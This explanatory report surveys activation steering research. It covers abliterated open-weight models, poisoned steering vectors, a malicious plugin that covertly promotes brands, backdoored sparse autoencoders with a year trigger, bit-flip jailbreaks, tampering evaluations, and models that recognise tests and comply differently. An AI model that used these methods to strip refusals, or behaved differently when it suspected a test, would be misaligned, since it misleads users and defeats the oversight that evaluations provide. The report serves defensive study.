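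Those models also have legitimate uses. People interviewed by NPR mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. The developer of the refusal-removing tool told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

Critics point out that a developer can't monitor or recall weights after publishing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to sign the letter, although he opposed a ban and agreed with much of what it said about access and competition. He disputed its claims about safeguards and defenders, arguing that a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing defences would take years. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones, and Amodei denied that it had ever sought a ban to protect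 its business. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open-weight models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run them.

The two sides disagree partly about how much an open-weight model adds to what an attacker could already do, which depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers say China's adoption of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. National rules would have limited reach, since Chinese models account for 38% of the uncensored model pages that 10a Labs identified.

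Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The International AI Safety Report also recommends testing before release, and Google and Meta say they already do it. For an open-weight model, testing only the intact version isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 97 before abliteration and 3 afterward. Developers would also need to test what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

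Another proposal is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its GPT-OSS models. Removing a model's refusals can't give it knowledge it never had. But Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that such a model might be too naive to recognise malicious use. Filtering would also do little against fraud or harassment, which mostly require ordinary knowledge.

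Tech Against Terrorism wants public sites to prohibit models with their safeguards removed, but it doesn't want to end open-weight releases. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also said people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful", since refusals can block useful work.

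A ban would not stop someone from downloading an original model and altering or steering it privately, and existing copies would survive elsewhere. It could still reduce casual misuse. 10a Labs found that the number of applications using uncensored models rose when the models became easier to install, months before new uploads surged. This suggests that convenience affects use even when the models are already available, although the timing alone doesn't prove that easier installation caused the rise.

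## Harmful steering files and other borderline cases

Someone can publish a small, harmful steering file that other people load alongside an unaltered copy of a well-known model. The file changes the model's activations, not its weights, but it reaches its victims through a download, as a backdoored model does.

Three questions help to place a case like this:

- Did the attack change the model's weights?
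- Did the attacker need access to the model while it was running?
- Did the person running the model intend the effect?

In the attack that Wang and Shu describe, the attacker hosts the model and controls where and how strongly to steer it. The weights stay the same, the attacker needs access throughout, and the person running the model is the attacker, so they intend the effect. With a backdoored model, the weights have been changed, the attacker doesn't need continued access, and the person running the model doesn't intend the effect. A harmful steering file fits neither category because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the attacker doesn't need continued access and the person running the model doesn't intend the effect.

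### How people share steering files

People share steering vectors, the texts used to compute them, and sparse autoencoders. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, can apply a downloaded vector with a single setting. People with other models can use the texts to compute their own vectors. Autoencoders take much more work to train, so researchers often reuse published ones. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) used public collections made for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

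People still share steering files much less than whole models, but security researchers already treat this sharing as a software supply chain, in which users depend on parts made by strangers. In *Steering in the Shadows*, Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) raised concerns about supply chains after using steering to make models more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts while still producing coherent text.

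*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight software packages for steering. None checked a steering file's signature or hash. Four could run arbitrary code when loading a file, so a malicious file could do much more than steer the model.

In the studies below, the researchers made the harmful files themselves. None of the studies reports finding one that someone else had published.

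### Poisoned texts

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested whether small changes to the paired texts used to compute a steering vector could make the vector weaken a model's refusals while still having its advertised effect. In their scenario, the victim downloads the texts, the vector and a recommended strength, and can recompute the vector to confirm that it came from those texts.

The researchers used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors for four harmless purposes: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold type. They changed 4–6% of the tokens they allowed themselves to alter. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "concise" for "short".

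With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20–55% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the vector's purpose. With clean vectors at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and purpose. In the eighth, Gemma with the clean lower-case vector, the rate was 25%.

The poisoned vectors also kept their advertised effect. On harmless requests, the share of answers in the intended language or format changed by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. Gemma's lower-case vector was again the exception, because even the clean version worked only 14% of the time. A user would have found it faulty whether or not it was poisoned.

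*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studied cruder changes. The researchers swapped the labels on some pairs of texts, or replaced whole pairs with random sentences or with examples of a different trait. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion weights and six behaviours, including seeking power and wealth.

A toy example shows why the type of change matters. Suppose each good pair contributes the difference (2, 0). If someone swaps the labels on 20% of the pairs, the average becomes

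0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (−2, 0) = (1.2, 0)

The vector is shorter but points the same way, so a user could compensate by steering harder. If someone instead replaces 20% of the pairs with examples of another trait, each contributing (0, 2), the average becomes

0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (1.6, 0.4)

This vector still promotes the first trait, but it also promotes the second. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Swapping labels mainly shortened the vector, while substituting examples of another trait also changed its direction. Steering generally still worked with 10–20% of the pairs changed, but became much less reliable beyond that. The second trait didn't always appear, and in some tests on the two larger models the replacement pairs didn't strengthen it.

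This tolerance is compatible with the result from Aidakhmetov and colleagues, who changed a smaller share of the material. Anderson and colleagues counted whole pairs rather than tokens and did not choose each change for its effect on the refusal direction.

### Malicious plugins

A steering plugin can contain more than one vector and a small component that chooses between them for each input. Yan and colleagues built a plugin advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It also steered the model towards a particular brand when a user asked an ordinary shopping question.

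They tested it with six brands, including Nike, Pepsi and Tesla. The ranges in the table run from the least-mentioned brand to the most-mentioned one:

| Model | Answers naming the brand, no plugin | Answers naming the brand, with plugin | Refusals of harmful requests, no plugin | Refusals of harmful requests, with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–58% | 62–96% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9–49% | 89–100% | 84% | 98% |
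| Mistral 7B | 4–47% | 76–87% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9–60% | 67–84% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11–53% | 69–87% | 92% | 96% |

The plugin worked as advertised, and the improvement for Mistral was large. Someone who tested only its effect on refusals would have had good reason to keep it. The hidden part sometimes weakened refusals when used alone, a side effect that the complete plugin masked. The hidden part of the Coca-Cola version, for example, lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 74% to 28%.

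A filter for dangerous content would probably not flag a recommendation for running shoes. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether the recommendations changed what anyone bought.

### Backdoored autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can be used to observe a model, but also to change what it computes. When someone steers with one, the program may replace the model's activation with the version that the autoencoder rebuilds. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the decoder, which does the rebuilding, and left the encoder, which identifies the features in an activation, unchanged.

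Suppose a feature has strength 2 and direction (1, 0), so it adds (2, 0) to the rebuilt activation. If an attacker changes the direction to (1, 0.1), the feature adds (2, 0.2) instead. A user looking at the list of active features would see the same feature at the same strength.

The researchers asked three models to write short programs. They trained each altered autoencoder to make the model add a line that prints "Hello World", which they chose because it is harmless and easy to spot. In a second version, the model was supposed to add the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and not when it gave 2023. They tried autoencoders at many points in each model, and the table gives the median across those points unless it says otherwise:

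| Model | Programs with the added line | Change in coding score | Correct response to both years | Best result for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | −1.4 points | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | −0.4 points | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | +12.2 points | 14.0% | 68.3% |

Without the alteration, none of the models added the line. The version with a trigger was unreliable almost everywhere, although it worked nearly perfectly at a few points in Gemma. Each result comes from a single training run, so the study doesn't show how much the rates vary between runs.

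The change in coding score is measured between the original autoencoder and the altered one. Llama's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because adding the original autoencoder had already reduced the share of tasks it solved from 67.6% to a median of 20.1%.

Ahlers and colleagues also ran standard quality tests on some of the autoencoders. One test measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones:

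loss recovered = (L(removed) − L(rebuilt)) / (L(removed) − L(original))

L is the model's prediction error with the activation removed, rebuilt or left unchanged. If those errors were 10, 4 and 2, the score would be (10 − 4)/(10 − 2), or 75%. For Gemma and Llama, the alteration changed the score by about half a percentage point at most. The score for one of Qwen's autoencoders fell from 76.8% to 60.5%, which a user who had the original could have noticed.

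This case complicates the question about weights because the attacker changes the autoencoder's weights but not the language model's. Ahlers and colleagues argue that users should treat an autoencoder as a working part of the system once its output feeds back into the model.

### What a user could check

A malicious upload is therefore not always a weight-level attack. In all three of these attacks, the language model's file is genuine, so checking that its weights are unaltered would reveal nothing wrong, and the user has to check the steering file as well. As with model weights, a hash or signature can confirm where the file came from but not that it is safe.

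Recomputing a vector doesn't help if someone has poisoned the texts, because the poisoned texts do produce that vector. Reading the texts helps only a little. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for harmful or tampered material, and it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of 320 clean ones. The poisoned texts made up 24 sets, so even if a user rejected every set with a flagged text, at least seven would have passed. An attacker could also run the same check first and replace whatever it flagged.

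Testing the steered model on harmful requests is more useful. Even at the lowest compliance rate in the study, 20%, a model would have only about a 1% chance of refusing 20 requests in a row, if the requests are independent (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). Running the same requests without the vector helps show whether the vector is responsible, since some models comply anyway. These tests would not expose the shopping plugin, which made models refuse more, and they could miss a backdoor with a trigger.

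A broader test would compare the model's replies with and without the file on many kinds of request, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the date. Ahlers and colleagues recommend this for autoencoders, along with hashes and signatures, but they did not test any of these defences. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors can produce behaviour that an observer can't tell apart, so replies can't identify which vector was used.

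A user who has the vector itself can measure its overlap with the refusal direction. The clean vectors in the poisoned-text study had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with it, positive or negative. The poisoned ones pointed partly away from refusal, with average similarities between −0.22 and −0.59. Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed this overlap and calculated how much of the damage the repair undid:

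share recovered = (poisoned rate − repaired rate) / (poisoned rate − clean rate)

If the harmful compliance rate were 45% with the poisoned vector, 12% after the repair and 5% with a clean vector, the repair would have removed 33 of the 40 percentage points added by the poisoning, or about 83%. The actual average was 82%, and the vectors kept their advertised effects. The same repair was much less effective on the vectors that Li and colleagues studied, which had weakened refusals by accident. This is probably because the poisoned vectors raised harmful compliance mainly through overlap, since the attack had been designed to increase it.

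Users could also reject any vector whose overlap with the refusal direction exceeds a limit. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried this against an attacker who knew the limit, using the lower-case vector for Llama. With a limit of 0.10, harmful compliance fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the clean vector's 4.3%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one vector on one model, and the attacker was still trying to weaken refusals through overlap. A limit of 0.10 would let through most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues found to weaken refusals, because those features hardly overlap with the refusal direction.

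Someone who computes a steering vector from shared texts can replace the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to unusual examples. Anderson and colleagues tested several such methods, and one removed most of the harm from swapped labels and unrelated examples. It was less reliable when the unwanted trait resembled the wanted one, and it sometimes gave less weight to the good examples instead. They did not test it against small wording changes spread across many texts.

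Yan and colleagues propose a defence that monitors a running model's activations for unusual changes. They say it cuts the plugin's success rate by 80%, but they don't report the experiment behind that figure.

The problem may be easier to avoid for a simple trait. Each vector in the poisoned-text study came from 20 pairs of texts, which a user could write instead of downloading. Few people could build their own replacement for a published autoencoder.

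### Default steering by a provider

Suppose a company steers its model for every customer, perhaps to make it more polite. The weights stay the same, the company has access throughout, and it intends the effect, so by the three questions this is ordinary steering. Whether it is misuse depends on what the steering does and what customers know about it. A disclosed change of tone is a product decision, but secretly steering the model to promote an advertiser would deceive customers, even though the company intended it.

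The question about intent therefore has to cover users as well as the operator. They may be the same person when someone runs a downloaded model, but they usually aren't on a hosted service. A vector added with good intentions can also weaken refusals without the company or its customers intending it.

It is unclear how common default steering is. Anderson and colleagues say that companies are building steering into widely used products, but the source they cite is a research paper on controlling character traits. Customers have few ways to find out whether a product uses it. *Steering Awareness* questions the usual assumption that a model can't tell when someone has modified its activations. If models could report steering reliably, customers would have one more way to check.

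### A vector saved as a bias term

Someone who steers a model at every token can save the vector in the model's file by adding it to a bias. This changes the weights, so the steering no longer requires access to the model while it runs. If an attacker publishes the file without disclosing the change, this is a weight-level attack, even though the model's replies match those of a steered model. If the uploader describes the change and the user wants it, the file is an ordinary modified model.

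The same vector can therefore count as misuse of steering or as an attack on the weights, depending on where someone stores it. Attackers aren't limited to a simple bias, since Yan and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues that turns steering into a hidden change to the weights that takes effect only when triggered.

### A weight altered only in memory

A running model's weights are stored in memory as bits (0s and 1s). *SBFA* (2025) explains that repeatedly activating one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. An attacker may therefore be able to change a weight without permission to edit it. One flipped bit can make a large difference. In a common 8-bit format, for example, flipping the first bit of 00000101 changes its value from 5 to −123.

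*Invisible Hands* (2025) cites an attack called PrisonBreak that made language models comply with harmful requests by flipping fewer than 25 bits. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), PrisonBreak worked on the memory of graphics processors, which most large models use.

The attack changes the weights, so it is a weight-level attack. But like steering, it happens while the model is running and leaves the stored file intact. The person running the model doesn't intend it.

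### What is changed and when

These cases are easier to classify if "what is changed" and "when it is changed" are separate questions. "When" has to refer to the moment the attacker acts, because activations exist only once a model is running:

| | Attacker acts before the run | Attacker acts during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change | Backdoored model, or a vector saved as a bias | Bits flipped in memory |
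| Activations change | Harmful steering file | Host steering users' conversations |

The usual contrast between steering and weight-level attacks covers only two of these four combinations: a host steering conversations and a backdoored model. The other two need different defences. To guard against a harmful steering file, the user has to inspect everything the program loads, since securing the server afterwards won't help. Checking files before the run won't catch flipped bits, so the operator has to protect the memory or check the weights again while the model is running.

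An attack on activations can outlast the request in which it began, even though the weights never change. Servers often keep the activations from the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* reports that a single flipped bit in these shared activations can cause errors that persist and accumulate.

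## What researchers learn by steering

Steering lets researchers test what causes a behaviour, which they can't do by recording activations alone. Suppose a direction is strongly active whenever a model refuses a request. The direction might help cause the refusals, or it might only reflect that the requests concern crime, while another part of the model causes the refusals. The recordings would look the same in both cases. If a researcher ablates the direction and the model stops refusing the same requests, that is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal.

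The effect is the difference between two averages on the same prompts:

effect = average score with steering − average score without steering

If a model normally refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 20 of them under steering, the effect is −70 percentage points.

### Random directions as a control

A strong push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering alone can make a model comply with harmful requests. A 70-point drop in refusals therefore doesn't show that the chosen direction was special. To check, researchers repeat the experiment with random directions. If those lower refusals by 65 points, the chosen direction had little effect beyond that of an arbitrary disturbance.

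Some prominent steering studies lack a random-vector control. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, describes an experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotions. Steering towards positive emotions made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher. The summary says the study linked an interpretable direction to harmful behaviour by an agent, but covered only one model and had no random vectors for comparison. Some of the effect could therefore have come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of direction.

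### Testing safeguards by tampering

Testing a model only with prompts shows the worst behaviour that those prompts produce, but another prompt might produce something worse. Trying every prompt is impossible. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that there are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. They propose also testing models with tampering attacks, which change activations or weights directly. They compare this to designing a building to bear several times its expected load.

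Their main experiment tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous biology knowledge. This gave them 65 models, including versions saved partway through training. They then tried 11 attacks on each model. Five used prompts, two disturbed the model's activations and four changed its weights.

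A good unlearning method removes the dangerous knowledge without harming the model's other abilities. Che and colleagues combined the two aims in one score:

unlearning score = (loss of hazardous knowledge − loss of general ability) / (original hazardous knowledge − chance)

Llama 3 8B originally answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A method called representation rerouting cut its accuracy to 26%, a loss of 0.44, and reduced the measure of general ability by 0.01. The score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.96, where 1 is ideal.

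The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly for four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

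A tester using only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering recovered most of it. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model's output was often not fluent.

The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK government's AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

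Changing activations contributed less than fine-tuning and was mainly useful for prediction, because models that were more vulnerable to it also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. For UK AISI's attack, the correlations were weaker, and the two tampering methods that Che and colleagues single out as still predictive both change weights. Adding tampering results to a forecast of the worst prompt attack raised the forecast's correlation with the actual result from 0.77 to 0.83, which means it explained about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

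Prompts could not have given the same information about an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model can tamper with it. Even so, Che and colleagues write that Meta's reported tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Testing a closed model by tampering with it can reveal weaknesses that a future prompt might exploit, but it can also exaggerate the danger from customers, who can only send text.

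All the models in the study came from Llama 3 8B, so others may respond differently. The researchers repeated the work on nine versions fine-tuned by developers, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether models vulnerable to one kind of attack were also vulnerable to the other. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit, which measures models' general ability as well as their harmful answers.

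### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when the prompt looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though most use the term for a pattern in the model's output or activations and don't claim that the model is conscious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a judgement on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

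Researchers can study the problem by changing whether a model recognizes a test while keeping the prompt the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tried this on three open-weight reasoning models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in details, such as whether a website was plausible or obviously made up. Another language model marked the passages in each chain of thought that suggested the request might be a test, and the researchers trained a probe to distinguish the activations for those passages from the rest. They used the probe's direction to edit the models' weights, so this was not activation steering in the strict sense.

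The edits had a large effect on how often the models' reasoning mentioned a test. These are the results for a sample of requests from HarmBench, which the researchers had not used to train the probe:

| Model | Unedited | Edited to reduce recognition | Edited to increase recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 22.9% | 0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 0% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.1% | 0% | 19.1% |

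The effect on behaviour was less clear. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench or from their own pairs. On harmful tasks that required tools, the result depended on the model and the task. When the task used realistic details, reducing recognition doubled Qwen3's compliance rate, while increasing recognition raised the rate in some models.

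The Qwen3 result could mean that the model refuses more when it recognises a test, in which case ordinary safety tests would make it look safer than it is. But the edit could also have weakened refusals directly, as random steering sometimes does. Comparing it with random edits that disturb the model equally would help distinguish between the two explanations.

It's also hard to confirm that an edit has removed a model's recognition that it is being tested, rather than only its mentions of being tested. Heidari and colleagues built a direction for each of six open-weight models by comparing prompts that announced a real user with prompts that announced an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction could distinguish published test questions from real users' messages. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random example of one kind above a random example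 of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer.

However, in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, a judge found no sign that the model had recognized a test. The correlation between the internal measure and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19. A model can therefore distinguish tests from ordinary messages internally without mentioning it in its answers.

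Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the judge's average score by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Pushing the other way didn't reliably lower the score, which was already close to zero. The two measures hardly correlate without steering, so a researcher who had only recorded activations would have missed that the direction can influence what a model writes about tests.

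Developers have used steering for the same purpose. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the model recognised tests more often as training progressed. Anthropic then steered the model with contrastive vectors and sparse-autoencoder features related to testing, which made it mention tests less often.

Other researchers tried a similar approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to a secondhand summary by gentic.news, they thought Anthropic had probably found a real change in behaviour under testing, but that steering might affect more than the model's recognition of a test. The summary says they advised caution about safety claims that rest on steering. Steering could also become a clue that a test is under way. *Steering Awareness* reports that a fine-tuned model could detect an added vector and name the concept it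 represented, such as London.

Testers can get some of this information from prompts alone, by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. UK AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), researchers had four models act as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety work. They also examined whether the models could tell the test from real use. This approach works on closed models, because the tester needs no access to activations.

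Realistic details don't completely stop a model from suspecting a test. In Abdelnabi and Salem's study, 43% of the passages in which QwQ-32B raised the possibility of a test came from requests with plausible details. Changing the prompt also changes the task, so a tester can't be sure which change altered the model's behaviour. Steering avoids that problem but has its own side effects, so it is most useful alongside realistic prompts.

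### Training data for safety detectors

A safety detector is a separate model that flags harmful or unreliable answers. Training one requires examples of bad answers, which well-trained models seldom produce. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could produce these examples.

Researchers steered two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, towards four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, invented facts, and claims that a supplied document doesn't support. They replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered answers, then trained detectors on the modified sets. For comparison, they trained other detectors on bad answers obtained with adversarial prompts.

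Steered answers produced a better detector than prompted answers for three of the four faults, but only 41 of the 136 combinations of settings beat prompting. Stronger steering made the fault more obvious but the answers less coherent and more alike. A detector trained on very similar examples may not recognise other forms of the same fault.

To find settings that avoid these problems, Deshpande and colleagues suggest a harmonic mean of three measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

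H = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

H is the harmonic mean of how clearly the answers show the fault (s), their coherence (c) and their diversity (d), so one low value pulls it down sharply. If s and c are both 0.9 but d is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and H is about 0.25. Across the faults, H tracked the quality of the resulting detectors more consistently than a score that left out diversity.

Prompting would often be good enough, since it did at least as well as steering in 95 of the 136 combinations. With so many settings to choose from, a few steering settings might beat prompting by luck. Prompting is also simpler, so steering makes most sense for a developer who has the resources to tune it and check the detector on separate data.

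### Stricter controls

Comparing a steering vector with random directions is a weak test. A random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the vector, so the comparison shows only that the vector has more effect than an unrelated push. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) developed a stricter audit and set its passing thresholds before seeing the results.

Researchers tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic against 960 alternative vectors, 320 of each of three kinds. Some were fully random. Others were random mixtures of the eight main patterns of variation in the model's activations. The rest came from the same pairs of texts as the real vector, but with the two texts swapped in a random selection of pairs. The researchers adjusted the strength of each alternative so that all 960 changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount,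 as measured by KL divergence.

If k of N alternatives do at least as well as the real vector, the estimated probability of such a strong result by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

None of the fully random directions did as well, so p is 1/321, or about 0.003. Four of the swapped-pair directions did, which gives 5/321, or about 0.016. The researchers then adjusted the values for having made three comparisons and required a result below 0.01:

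| Alternative directions | Did better than the real vector | Adjusted p | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Mixtures of main patterns | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Swapped pairs | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

The failure is less damaging than it looks, because many of the swapped-pair directions resembled the real vector. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and all four that did better than the real vector were above 0.8. A toy case in which every pair contributes the difference (2, 0) shows why. Swapping some pairs changes the average's length and perhaps its sign, but the average still lies along (1, 0). After the researchers adjust its strength, it is either the real vector or its exact opposite. Luo and colleagues conclude that the comparison is still valid under its assumptions but can't show whether the vector beats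 unrelated alternatives.

The audit also required the vector to work on the questions where it had the least effect, and the vector failed this test against all three kinds of alternative. The researchers had not measured how well the test could detect a real effect, so they treat the failure as a lack of proof. Another vector, which steered from English to French, did pass the complete audit in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model, although small departures from the statistical assumptions could have reversed that result.

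Even a vector that passes may not correspond to anything the model normally uses, since many other vectors can have the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath showed. Steering shows that a change along one direction is enough to alter the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

### Behaviours that are hard to steer

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with simply asking the same model to behave that way. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour. The averages for four of their five categories were:

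| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general tendencies and much worse for characters that require specific knowledge. It also made answers less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting.

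These rankings depend on the set-up. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and harmful tendencies peaked lower. They also found that the gap between the two sets of examples used to build a vector did not predict how well the vector would work (correlation −0.045), so researchers can't use it to tell beforehand which behaviours will respond.

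*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined how consistently steering vectors work and how well they carry over to different prompts. According to Bas and Novak, it found that many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength the researchers tried, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

### What a failed steering test shows

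If a company steers its model in 100 directions and none makes it comply with a harmful request, the model may have robust safeguards, or the company may have tried the wrong directions. If 1% of all directions would work, 100 random ones would all fail about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 500 directions, the chance falls below 1%, but this calculation assumes the directions are chosen at random. An attacker can search for more effective directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did by combining random ones.

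A steering test might fail to produce harmful answers because the model gives them only when several directions change together, or because the steering is too weak to have an effect or so strong that the model writes nonsense. A useful report of a failed test would therefore include what the researchers tried and whether the model could still do ordinary work under the same steering.

The company could learn more by first planting a known harmful behaviour in a copy of the model and checking that the test finds it. If the test misses the planted behaviour, finding nothing in the original is almost no evidence that the original is safe. If the test catches it, finding nothing in the original is more reassuring, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues used learned steering vectors to search for a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what harmful action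 it caused. They recovered triggers from models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic cases.

When steering fails to suppress a behaviour, the result is equally ambiguous. If a model still behaves well after steering meant to stop it recognising a test, its good behaviour may not depend on that recognition, or the steering may have removed only the words about testing from its reasoning without stopping the recognition itself.

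A successful steering attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. It shows that the model can produce the harmful answer when its activations are changed in that way, so anyone able to make the change can get that answer. Ordinary prompts might never have the same effect.

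## The arguments for and against publishing steering research

A published steering attack can help developers find a weakness in their models, but it can also help other people exploit it. Researchers often discuss this problem in a short ethics or impact statement near the end of a paper. Six of these statements, which are examples rather than a survey of the field, show how researchers justify publication. These researchers seldom measured the risks and benefits they describe.

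### An early statement from 2024

Arditi and colleagues write that anyone who studies jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's refusals, must ask whether the work enables new harms. Their answer mainly concerns open-weight models and the form of ablation that edits the weights. People could already remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, but ablation is simpler because it needs no training or examples of harmful answers. The researchers concede that this "marginally lowers the bar" but don't believe it substantially changes the risk of releasing a model's weights.

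They also argue that showing how easily people can get around current safeguards helps scientists agree on their limits, which they consider crucial for policy and further research. The models of 2024 may have posed little risk, they write, but later ones could pose much more.

The two parts of this argument become harder to reconcile as models improve. If later models are more dangerous, an easy way to remove their refusals also matters more, and nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it. The growth in abliterated models on Hugging Face since then shows that many people wanted a simple method, but not how much harm followed or how many of those people would otherwise have used fine-tuning.

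### Four premises

Other researchers have since given further reasons for publishing. Combined with the 2024 statement, they make an argument with four premises:

- Steering requires white-box access.
- People with that access usually have other ways to obtain harmful output.
- The basic methods are already public.
- The findings help defenders.

If all four are true, one more steering paper should add little risk and some benefit. But none of the six statements contains the whole argument.

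*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to steer only some of the tokens in a reply, relies mostly on the first premise. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026), which builds steering vectors from the examples that taught a model when to refuse, uses the first and third premises. Bas and Novak also mention access to activations, but as a danger.

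The other two statements acknowledge the risk without arguing that it is small. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, warns that a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe when reversed. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, calls steering "inherently dual use" and deliberately tested it in both directions.

| Source | White-box access needed | Other ways to get harmful output | Basic methods already public | Findings help defenders |
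|---|---|---|---|---|
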